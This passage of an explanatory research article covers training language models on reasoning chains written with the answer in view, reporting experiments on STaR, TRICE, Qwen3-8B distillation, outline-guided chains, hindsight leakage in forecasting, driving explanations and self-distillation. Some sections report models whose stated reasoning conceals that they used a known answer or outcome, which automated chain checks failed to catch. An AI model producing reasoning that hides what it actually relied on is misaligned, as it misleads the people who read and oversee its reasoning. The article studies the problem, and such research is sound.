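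The comparison with DAPO is more informative than the comparison with the starting score. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the untrained model was probably losing points for reasons other than bad reasoning, such as failing to finish. The method also includes ordinary training on question-only chains, so its lead over DAPO is evidence for the method as a whole, not for the hint alone.

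### How TRICE gets the weights right

The method of Phan and colleagues, called TRICE, starts from the same formula but relies much less on the hint. It aims to increase log P(y | x), the log-probability of the correct answer given the question, averaged over all the chains the model might write. The direction in which to change the model is

gradient of log P(y | x) = average of the gradient of log P(z | x), over chains z drawn from P(z | x, y)

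The chains must come from the posterior, but the model learns to write them from the question alone.

To draw such chains, TRICE stores one chain for each question. The first may come from a prompt that contains the answer. Each time the question comes up in training, the model writes a new chain without seeing the answer, and the new chain replaces the stored one only if it is correct. The model then trains on the stored chain if that chain is correct.

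This replacement rule is a special case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. In general, the algorithm accepts a new chain with probability

min(1, P(y | x, new chain) / P(y | x, old chain))

A chain here either ends in the right answer or doesn't, so the ratio is 1 when both chains are correct and 0 when only the old one is. Over many visits, the stored chains approach the posterior if the model changes slowly enough. A hinted chain is kept only until the model first reaches the right answer without seeing it. If the model solves a question once in a hundred tries, that takes about a hundred visits, so hinted chains last longest on the hardest questions.

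TRICE therefore gets the right weights by sampling without the answer. Phan and colleagues had less success when they sampled chains from a model that saw the answer and then corrected the weights. In one example, about renovating a house to sell it, that model calculated a profit of −$10,000 and then gave the correct answer, $70,000, without explanation.

They tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, training only a learned prompt and leaving the model itself unchanged. The table shows accuracy for versions that start without human-written chains. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

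| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR, with hints | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues stopped using hints even for the first stored chain, because hints slowed learning and gave worse results. Both methods that beat STaR there used only chains generated without access to the answer. But STaR was also at a disadvantage because it kept a single chain per question and trained on it for many steps, until the model had nearly memorised it. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the hint.

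### Changing only the prompt

In July 2026, researchers published an experiment designed to isolate that effect. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, wrote two chains for each maths problem from the question alone. It wrote two more from a prompt that added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. The researchers used a program to check the final answers and kept the first correct chain of each kind, which gave them a correct pair for 935 problems.

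They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the 935 answer-blind chains and another on the 935 answer-conditioned chains, using the same settings. Each training text contained a question and a chain but no hint. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output. Here both started as the same model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems outside the training set, averaged over three runs. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and AIME is a selective American school contest.

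| Test | Answer-blind training | Answer-conditioned training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, two hardest levels | 92.6 | 72.5 | 20.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500. Training on its own answer-blind chains left that score almost unchanged, while training on answer-conditioned chains reduced its correct answers by about a sixth. In one run, the answer-blind student solved 86 MATH-500 problems that the answer-conditioned student missed, and missed 8 that the answer-conditioned student solved. The AIME figure comes from only 60 problems, but the difference between the two students was at least 26.7 points in every run.

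The answer-conditioned chains were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which might have hurt the student by itself. To check, the researchers cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its counterpart and trained another student on the shortened chains. That student scored 95.0 on MATH-500, so the shorter length doesn't explain the loss.

### Chains that state the answer early

The most visible difference between the two kinds of chain was where the answer first appeared. The researchers measured it with an answer-first rate, or AFR:

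AFR = (chains that first state the answer within the first 20% of their reasoning) / (all chains that the program can score)

The difference between the two rates is

ΔAFR = AFR of answer-conditioned chains − AFR of answer-blind chains

For Qwen3-8B, the rates were roughly 47% and 26%, and ΔAFR was 20.8 points. When answer-conditioned chains stated the answer early, they usually did so almost immediately. About 42% of answer-conditioned chains contained the answer within the first 5% of the reasoning, compared with 13% of answer-blind chains.

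To find out whether the early-answer chains did the damage, the researchers split the answer-conditioned set. In 438 chains the answer came early, and in 497 it came late or not at all before the final line. They trained a student on each group. Since the problems in the two groups also differed, they trained two more students on the answer-blind chains for the same problems. The MATH-500 scores from one run were:

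| Problems | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains |
|---|---|---|
| The 438 with an early answer in the answer-conditioned chain | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| The other 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 |

The early-answer chains lowered the score by 29.8 points, and the late-answer chains lowered it by 8.6. Over three runs, the early-answer chains lowered it by an average of 16.9 points more than the late-answer chains did. Because the late-answer chains also did some harm, a developer who deletes every chain with an early answer removes most of the problem but not all.

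The researchers then edited each early-answer chain by deleting only the line that first stated the answer. This typically removed about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the chain. A student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8 instead of 64.2.

Stating the answer early isn't always harmful. On the same 438 problems, almost half of the answer-blind chains also stated the answer early, and the student trained on them still scored 94.0. This is probably because a model that sees only the question has to work out or guess an answer before stating it, and a student can learn to do the same. In an answer-conditioned chain, the early answer may have been copied from the prompt. The student's prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the student learns to state one at a point where it has no good way to get it.

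### Answers that never arrive

Part of the loss came from responses with no answer that the program could read. This happened on 15.4% of MATH-500 problems for the student trained on early-answer chains, 1.6% for the student trained on late-answer chains, and about 1% or less for the two answer-blind students.

Allowing longer responses didn't close the gap. When the researchers scored the main pair of students at various limits on response length, the gap was widest at about 8,000 tokens and was still about 16 points at the full limit of 32,768. On problems that both students finished, the answer-conditioned student trailed by 9.5, 9.1 and 7.3 points in the three runs. This is roughly half of the full penalty, so the training also made completed reasoning less accurate.

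The evidence that the student learned to answer first is weaker. In 48.7% of its own MATH-500 chains, it stated its final answer within the first 20% of the text, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both solved, the rates were 45.4% and 35.6%. But its chains were longer, so the first 20% covered more text. When the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead, the difference on problems of similar difficulty shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

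### Seeing the answer and being asked to justify it

The prompt in the main experiment made two changes at once: it revealed the answer and asked for reasoning towards it. To separate their effects, the researchers kept the answer in the prompt and changed the instruction.

| Prompt given to the writer of the chains | Points lost on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that reaches it | 16.2 |
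| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 4.3 |
| Answer shown, with neutral instructions (two versions) | 0.7 to 1.3 |

The model could read the answer before writing its first word in all of these conditions, yet almost all of the loss disappeared when the prompt didn't include a request for a justification. The neutral figures may be slightly too favourable because those students trained with a different memory-saving technique. An answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2 in its one run. Compared with that score, the loss with neutral prompts is about two points, still much smaller than the 16.2-point loss.

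A strict form of the earlier-text requirement would ban the answer from everything the writer can read. Judged by the quality of the training data, this ban is stricter than necessary, at least for this model and these problems. The neutral prompts violated it on every chain but did little harm. It mattered much more whether the prompt pushed the model to use the answer. This fits the original requirement, which rules out steps that use a later answer but allows the answer to be visible if the steps don't use it.

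The weaker rule is much harder to enforce. A developer can check whether a prompt contained the answer, but can't always tell from a chain whether the model used it. Telling the model to derive first isn't a reliable fix, since it did worse than giving no particular instruction about how to treat the answer. This may be because an instruction about when to reveal the answer makes the answer more prominent, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

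The choice of problems may also make the neutral prompts look better than they are. Qwen3-8B had solved all 935 without help in at most two attempts, so it didn't need the answer. On a problem beyond its ability, a model would have more reason to use the answer, whatever the instruction. Leaving the answer out of the prompt avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

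### Code and multiple-choice questions

In programming, a reference solution takes the place of a final answer, and a program counts as correct if it passes the tests. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write 379 matched pairs of chains, one chain in each pair with the reference solution in view and one without, and kept only those whose code passed. The student trained on chains written with the solution in view solved 58.8% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 68.3% for the student trained on the other chains. The gap was 11.9, 5.3 and 11.3 points in the three runs. On HumanEval+, a similar set, the gap was 9.2 points, but that estimate is only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

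Copying was also visible in these chains, with a verbatim fragment of the reference solution appearing in the first fifth of the reasoning in 13.0% of the answer-conditioned chains, compared with 1.3% of the answer-blind ones. Again, cutting the answer-blind chains to matching lengths made almost no difference to the student.

The penalty disappeared on multiple-choice tests. The answer-blind student scored 54.8 on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 37.6 on GPQA-Diamond, while the answer-conditioned student scored 54.0 and 40.2. The researchers attribute this to the tests requiring students to choose an option and do little derivation.

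That is plausible for MMLU but less convincing for GPQA-Diamond, which includes physics and chemistry problems that need several steps. Lin and colleagues raised a small model's GPQA-Diamond score by training it to reason. With only 198 questions, the test may also be too small to reveal a moderate loss. The result does rule out a drop as large as the one on AIME.

### Predicting the loss in other models

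The researchers repeated the experiment with seven other reasoning models, each trained on its own chains. They wanted to know whether ΔAFR, which requires only a sample of chains, could predict the loss before anyone trained a student. The table lists the models by their MATH-500 scores before training. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had three runs each, and every other row comes from a single run.

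| Model | ΔAFR | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
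| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The correlation between ΔAFR and the loss is 0.96, but with eight models the uncertainty is considerable (95% interval 0.79 to 0.99). The researchers recorded predictions for four of the models before evaluating the trained students. They predicted a loss of 17.4 points for Nemotron-8B and observed 17.6. The other three predictions were too low by 1.3 to 5.4 points, all within the stated margin of about nine.

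The relationship remains untested at higher values of ΔAFR. Phi-4-reasoning had the highest value of any model tested, 45.5, but both of its students scored below 5% accuracy, including the one trained on answer-blind chains. Most of the students' responses got stuck in repetitive loops and ran past the length limit, so the researchers left the model out.

In these tests, each model learned from its own chains, so the loss could come from a weakness in the model rather than in the data. Training Qwen3-8B on chains from other models helps to separate the two. It scored 14.8 points lower after training on Nemotron's answer-conditioned chains than on Nemotron's answer-blind ones, and the gap was 10.2 points with chains from GLM. The results varied much more when the small Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B's chains. The gap was 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs, and even the answer-blind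 chains lowered the small model's score by about seven points.

### Does a student near its ceiling exaggerate the loss?

Qwen3-8B had little to gain from answer-conditioned chains, because it trained on its own output, on problems it could already solve, and started with a MATH-500 score above 95. Any harm from the chains would therefore show up in full, with little improvement to offset it.

A high starting score can't fully explain the gap, because the gap was largest on AIME, where the answer-blind student had plenty of room to improve. The gap also appears in weaker models, though it looks different. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 79.6 and improved with both kinds of chain, reaching 89.7 with answer-blind chains and 82.4 with answer-conditioned ones. The gain from answer-conditioned chains was less than a third of the gain from answer-blind ones.

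Three models in the table have similar values of ΔAFR, between 9.3 and 11.1. Their starting scores were 79.6, 88.2 and 94.4, and their losses were 7.3, 8.8 and 12.2 points, respectively. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the loss is somewhat larger for a student near its ceiling. Across all eight models, ΔAFR still predicts the loss well after adjusting for the starting score, with a partial correlation of 0.91. A reasonable reading is that the high starting score turned a smaller gain into an outright loss and probably enlarged the gap, but didn't create it.

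Answer-blind chains can do harm too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 12 points when it trained on its own, and the answer-conditioned version lost only slightly more.

These results don't contradict STaR's gains, because all eight models are far stronger than GPT-J was in 2022. A model that solves 3% of school maths problems can improve a lot by imitating mediocre chains, perhaps even just by learning the format of a solution, but imitating them is more likely to weaken a model that already reasons well.

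### Hints for problems the model has failed

The 935 problems also differ from STaR's hinted questions because the experiment needed a correct answer-blind chain for each one. That requirement excludes the problems that STaR uses hints for, which are the ones the model failed. On those problems, only an answer-conditioned chain is available, so a developer can't choose an answer-blind one instead.

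The researchers therefore ran a version closer to STaR. They added hinted chains for the problems the model had failed to the correct answer-blind chains, and compared training on this mix with training on the answer-blind chains alone. For Qwen3-8B, hinted chains made up 45.8% of the mix and lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6% and lowered the score from 92.2 to 90.7, still well above its score of 79.6 before training.

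If the damage were proportional to the share of hinted chains, Qwen3-8B would have lost about 7.4 points instead of 4.0. The researchers suggest that the student also learned something new from the failed problems, which offset part of the harm. This benefit was not large enough in either model to make the hinted chains worth including.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *HEAL* that hints can help if a developer uses them more selectively. Their teacher model, Qwen3-32B, failed all 64 attempts at about 13% of AIME 2025 problems, and ordinary filtering would discard those problems. When the teacher was simply shown the answer, it sometimes wrote chains such as "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36."

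In their method, the teacher first attempts the problem without help. If the attempt fails, the teacher returns to the step in its first third where uncertainty about the next token rises most sharply. It resumes from just before that step with a hint, so only the part of the finished chain after that point is conditioned on the answer.

A second component looks for shortcuts in the hinted chains by giving each step a suspicion ratio:

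suspicion = (how surprising the step is, given the question and earlier steps) / (how uncertain the correct answer remains after the step)

The teacher model provides both quantities without the answer in its prompt. A step that suddenly states the answer is surprising and leaves almost no uncertainty, so its ratio is high. The method ignores the last two steps, where stating the answer is normal, and scores each chain by the highest ratio among the remaining steps. In one setting, it discards the 20% of chains with the highest scores.

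Zhang and colleagues found that students trained this way did better than students trained by ordinary distillation. Their method also introduces the data in three stages and repeats the hardest examples, so the improvement doesn't come from the hints alone. Its filter is closer to the earlier-text requirement than a correctness filter is, because it measures how likely each step was without the answer. But a real insight can also be surprising and settle the answer at once, and the ratio doesn't distinguish it from a shortcut.

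## Telling the writer to ignore a known answer, or not showing it at all

A developer who shows a model the answer can also tell it to reason as if the answer were unknown. Peng and colleagues tested this on open-ended requests, where the answer is a whole reply that no program can check. They took 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a large model, Qwen3-Max, draft and refine a reply to each. They then gave each request and its reply to a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which wrote a chain of thought leading from the request to the reply.

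A correctness filter does not help here, because the developer fixed the reply in advance. Peng and colleagues instead measured how much each chain depended on the reply.

### Three measures of dependence

Write x for the request, y for the reply and z for the chain. The simplest measure is the overlap in words:

overlap = Σ idf(w) × min(count of w in z, count of w in y) / Σ idf(w) × (count of w in y)

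The sums run over the words w in the reply, excluding very common words and any that appear in the request. The weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. The score ranges from 0, when the chain repeats none of the counted words, to 1, when it repeats all of them.

A chain can avoid those words and still follow the reply closely. To detect this, Peng and colleagues measure how much more certain the model is about each next token when it can see the reply:

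dependence = average over positions t of [H(next token | x, z up to t) − H(next token | x, y, z up to t)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. To save computation, they take the average over five points between 10% and 90% of the way through the chain.

The remaining measure asks how far the chain gives the reply away. Let L be the average log₂ probability that the model assigns to each token of the reply. Then

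predictability = [L(y | x, z) − L(y | x)] / [−L(y | x)]

with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. Suppose the model gives each token of the reply a probability of 1/4 from the request alone and 1/2 after reading the chain. L rises from −2 to −1, so predictability is 0.5.

Overlap and predictability would both penalise a good solution to 17 × 24, since any correct derivation contains 408 and makes it certain. They suit long replies better, where the reasoning can determine what to say without determining the wording. Token-by-token dependence is closest to the requirement that reasoning depend only on earlier text, because it compares the same prefix with and without the answer. But it detects only changes in certainty, so it would miss a case where seeing the answer made the model prefer a different token with equal confidence.

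### An instruction to hide the reply

The neutral prompt asked for a detailed account of the reasoning from the question to the solution. Another prompt told the model three times not to state or hint at anything in the solution. The strictest version also forbade any sign that the model had seen the solution, and threatened severe punishment "by the Almighty Ruler".

The table puts all three measures on a common scale, where 0 is roughly the level of answer-blind chains and 50 is roughly the middle of the four methods. The last row is the alternative Peng and colleagues propose.

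| Prompt | Word overlap | Token-by-token dependence | Predictability of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the reply | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the reply, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to hide the reply slightly reduced word overlap but increased token-by-token dependence by about five points. A direct comparison of the model's predictions with and without the reply, which also detects changes in the preferred token, gave the same ranking of the neutral prompt and the hiding prompts.

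Peng and colleagues compare the result to a psychology finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. The model may have to keep checking what the reply contains to avoid hinting at it. They suggest ways to test this explanation, such as measuring the model's attention to the reply while it writes, but have not yet run these tests.

The increase is not well established, and with Qwen3-8B it was only about one point. An earlier version of the work reported a similar increase on a different measure, based on how uncertainty rises and falls along the chain. That increase largely disappeared when Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis with answer-blind chains as the baseline, and the measure turned out to depend heavily on chain length. The safer conclusion is that telling the model to hide the reply did not make its reasoning more independent of the reply.

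This seems compatible with *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the July experiment with Qwen3-8B, although an instruction to derive the answer first recovered most of the lost accuracy there. That instruction let the model state the answer at the end, as any solver would, whereas the prompts of Peng and colleagues forbade hints of the reply throughout, which would be hard to obey even in an honest derivation. The July experiment also used maths problems, while Peng and colleagues used open-ended requests. The measures are compatible too, since a student can learn well from chains whose writer consulted the answer at every token.

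### An outline before the chain

The alternative has two stages. The model first reads the request and the reply and writes an outline, usually of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference, checking or backtracking, and a short description of what to do that leaves out the result. For example, "calculate the ratio" is allowed, but "calculate 0.5" is not. The model then writes the full chain from the request, the reply and the outline.

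This lowered all three measures and raised the share of chains in the lower half of the scale for both dependence and predictability from 38.0% to 54.8%. A judge model found that 98.9% of the chains still led towards the same kind of reply, so they had not simply gone off topic.

However, the improvement came late in the chain. A quarter of the way through, outline-guided chains had made the reply more predictable by 0.037 bits per token, compared with 0.014 for neutral chains. They revealed less than neutral chains only towards the end, finishing at 0.111 compared with 0.141. An outline drawn from the reply may reveal its general direction early without revealing the details.

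Peng and colleagues also trained students on 100,000 chains of each kind, written by a much larger model. In another version, they first trained that larger model to write good outlines and chains. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the student. In ArenaHard, a judge model scores responses to open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests models on conversations with several turns.

| Training chains | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
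|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the reply | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the reply, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The best outline-guided student beat the students trained on hidden-reply chains by about 10 points on AIME. But every student scored much lower than the model had before training. Peng and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the training requests, which contained little competition mathematics. The test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

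A smaller experiment with 16,000 requests included answer-blind chains. Students trained on the best of three answer-blind attempts scored 46.7 on ArenaHard, compared with 44.0 for neutral chains and 48.2 for outline-guided ones. When a different model did the writing and judging, the outline's lead over the answer-blind chains shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4. The trained writer did much better in both cases, at 55.1 and 44.0, but this may be partly due to its extra training. For a developer without such a writer, using the best of three answer-blind attempts works almost as well as using an outline based on the answer.

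The outline method also leaves the reply visible in both stages. Peng and colleagues state the problem as an inequality, in which I(a; b) is the information that a carries about b and S is the outline:

I(y; z | x) ≤ I(y; S | x) + I(y; z | x, S)

A short, abstract outline limits the first term on the right, but nothing limits the second, because the model can still read the reply while it writes the chain. They did not try removing the reply at that stage. When they replaced it with a different reply and had the model write again, the chain's content words changed almost as much as with the neutral prompt (0.856 compared with 0.903, where 1 means no words in common). Even without the reply, the second stage would start from an outline written with the reply in view.

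### Pretending not to know the outcome

Models can also know an answer from their training data. Waiting for new events can take months or years, so people who test forecasting often use past ones and tell the model to ignore what happened after a given date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* compares this pretended ignorance with real ignorance. Nine models forecast the answers to 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The outcome came before the end of every model's training data for 201 of the questions, and after it for the other 276. The prompt told the models to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023.

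The test scores each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models would score about the same on both sets of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data covers elections and wars heavily.

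Human forecasters found the two sets about equally difficult, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so harder questions probably don't explain the gap. Comparing two models gives stronger evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered events in the last three months of 2024, while GPT-5.1's did not. On questions from those months, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could know.

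Reading the chains would not have exposed the leak. An automated check for references to events after the cut-off passed 98.8% of the chains from reasoning models, but those models' scores on the two sets differed by 0.097. Chains from other models passed slightly less often, but those models had a smaller gap of 0.067.

One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a historical rate of 10–20% and forecast 4%, which was close to the truth. A forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing, so this chain of thought alone can't show whether the answer leaked. The leak can be seen only in the average over many questions.

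### How the instruction is worded

The wording and placement of the instruction make some difference. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, compared "Assume today is May 1, 2009" with "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". Both set the same boundary, but models leaked less with the second, which is more explicit. They also leaked less when the instruction came before the question rather than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the phrasing without checking whether each fact was available by the date.

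Wording the prompt well didn't solve the problem. The table shows how often three leading models from early 2026 gave the real outcome of an event when the prompt set the cut-off 1 or 30 days before the event.

| Model | 1 day before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.5% |

Ding and colleagues count every correct answer as a leak. This probably overstates leakage when the cut-off is one day before the event, because by then the event is often easy to predict without knowing the outcome. That explanation is less convincing for Gemini, whose leak rate hardly fell when the cut-off moved back a month.

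They also had a stronger model judge whether candidate answers respected a given cut-off and explain why. They then trained a smaller model to write these critiques, but never on the answers themselves. For Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the rate of correct outcomes from 76.75% to 0.75%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning had reduced it only to 56%. The near-zero rate may partly reflect the model declining to predict, which also counts as avoiding a leak. When the same model wrote encyclopedia-style articles, about one claim in seven still came from after the cut-off.

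### Dating each claim

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split the reasoning chain into single factual claims and search for the earliest date each was publicly known. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the cut-off. If a claim gives only a year, they use the last day of that year.

A leaked claim may be a passing remark or the basis of the whole forecast. To tell these apart, they give each claim i a weight φᵢ, its Shapley value. Imagine giving the model the claims one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value is the average change in the forecast's score when that claim arrives. Twenty claims have more than a million possible subsets, so in practice they estimate the values from a sample. The final measure is

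leaked share = (sum of |φᵢ| over leaked claims) / (sum of |φᵢ| over all claims)

If three claims have values of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and only the one worth 0.3 leaked, the leaked share is 30%.

The measure therefore covers both where a claim came from and how much the forecast depends on it.

When prompts set a cut-off date, the leaked share was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 on 1,942 questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training. The share was 0.6% or less on 827 questions whose outcomes came too late to be learned in training, so the method rarely raises false alarms.

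Giving the models a web search limited to pages from before the cut-off made the leaks worse, raising the shares to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. Even on the later questions, where memory could not help, search produced shares of 17% to 19%, because websites often misdate pages or edit them later.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding a check after the search. A supervising program removes leaked claims, the model searches again, and a final step makes the forecast from only the question and the approved claims. This reduced the leaked shares to between 0.8% and 1.8%. For Qwen3.5-35B, accuracy fell from 85.4% with unchecked search to 83.9%, still above the 80.5% without search.

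The loss in performance depended on how much the model had relied on later knowledge. One task asked Qwen3.5-35B to rank stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, before anyone could have foreseen the pandemic. With unchecked search, the leaked share was 73.3% and the ranking score was 0.724 out of 1. The check reduced these to 12.2% and 0.613. On Supreme Court cases, where older rulings and arguments provide most of the useful evidence, performance changed by less than two points.

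A forecast with a low leaked share can still rely on leaked knowledge, because the method can only date claims that appear in the text. The ceasefire chain would probably pass. The final step has the same weakness, since removing a fact from the prompt doesn't remove it from the model's memory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge without erasing it, but it may not even block knowledge that influences a forecast without appearing as a claim.

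### Keeping the answer out of view

The reliable way to test a model's forecasting is on events that happened after its training data ended, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* recommends. Developers can also train a model only on texts from before a chosen date, but they then need a new model for each date.

An answer in the prompt is easier to withhold. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured its influence by replacing the correct answer shown to a teacher model with a random wrong one. The teacher's reasoning ended in the planted answer four to five times as often as the reasoning of a teacher whose prompt had no place for an answer. The second teacher could match the planted answer only by chance, at an expected rate of (1 − a) / (C − 1), where a is the fraction of questions it gets right and C is the number of options per question. That rate is 10% for a teacher that is right 70% of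 the time on four-option questions.

The same issue arises in self-driving when explanations of a car's decisions rely on later events. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation and then plans the car's path. Training it requires recordings of real driving with written explanations of what the car did. The paper criticises existing datasets because their annotators often saw the whole recording and used later events to explain earlier decisions. Suppose a car slows down for a red light and a pedestrian steps out two seconds later. An annotator who has seen both events may write that the car slowed for the pedestrian. A model trained on that explanation learns to justify decisions with events it could not yet have seen.

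Nvidia's rule is that all the evidence in an explanation must come from what the car had already observed. Its annotators follow a fixed procedure:

1. Choose the moment of decision, usually about half a second before the car starts to react.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment and list anything that could affect the decision, such as a traffic light or a stopped car.
3. Watch those two seconds and the following six. Discard the example if the driving was unsafe or illegal.
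4. Select what the car did from a list of 15 driving decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, with at most one for speed and one for steering.
5. Write an explanation using only the factors from step 2, plus the route and traffic rules where they apply.

A different annotator checks each explanation, and experienced auditors review 10% to 20% of them.

This procedure withholds future evidence but not the decision being explained. By step 5, the annotators know what the car did, so they are still writing answer-conditioned chains. They can't cite the pedestrian who appeared later, but they can pick whichever factor on their list best fits the outcome. The rule ensures that the model could have seen the stated reason, but it doesn't ensure that the driver acted for that reason.

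People wrote or checked only about 10% of the explanations. For the rest, models such as GPT-5 received the complete recording and the car's later path, and were told to take the causal factors from the first two seconds. Most of the dataset therefore depends on the kind of instruction that the forecasting models often failed to follow. Showing the labelling model only those two seconds when it lists the factors would enforce the rule.

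To evaluate the explanations, Nvidia had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 examples. The questions covered the driving decision, the factors cited and whether those factors explained the decision. GPT-5 agreed with human judges 92% of the time. The structured explanations scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. But the two kinds differed in several ways, including the structured explanations' use of a fixed list of decisions, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of excluding the future.

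The driving tests are similarly limited because none includes a model trained on explanations that cite the future. Their results do suggest that explanations help. On difficult recordings, the researchers measured the average distance between the car's real path over six seconds and the closest of six predicted paths. This error was 0.868 metres for a model trained with explanations and 0.994 metres for one trained on paths alone. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, explanations reduced the rate of leaving the road from 17% to 11%. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

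When further training rewarded only the quality of the car's explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of planned paths that matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%. Also rewarding agreement between path and explanation raised that share to 85% without lowering the grade.

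## Training against a copy of the model that sees the solution

Information about the answer can leak into training even when whoever writes the training text can't see the answer. In on-policy self-distillation, a training method from 2026, the student writes its own chains from the question alone, so every chain depends only on earlier text. A copy of the same model that has read the reference solution then scores each token. The student learns from these scores, which are the only way information about the solution can reach it.

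### How the informed copy scores a chain

In the version that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced, one training step works as follows:

1. The student reads a question x and writes a chain z.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from before training, receives the question, a reference solution r and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's chain, it computes how likely each possible next token would be.
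3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The training objective is

loss = average over positions t of D(T ‖ S)

T = P₀(next token | x, r, z up to t)

S = P(next token | x, z up to t)

P₀ is the model before training and P is the student. D measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match.

A simpler version scores only the token that the student wrote:

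score = log₂ T(token) − log₂ S(token)

Suppose the student writes "17 × 4 = 78", giving the 78 a probability of 0.1. A teacher that has read "17 × 4 = 68" might give the 78 a probability of 0.001, for a score of −6.6, which marks exactly where the student went wrong. But if the student then writes "Wait" to check a line, with a probability of 0.2, the score might also be negative. A teacher that has seen the result has little reason to check and might give "Wait" a probability of 0.01, for a score of −4.3. This would train the student to check less, even though it still needs to.

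STaR keeps or discards whole chains, whereas self-distillation gives feedback on every token, even in a wrong chain. The table shows the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models on four sets of competition problems. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses per question and rewards the correct ones.

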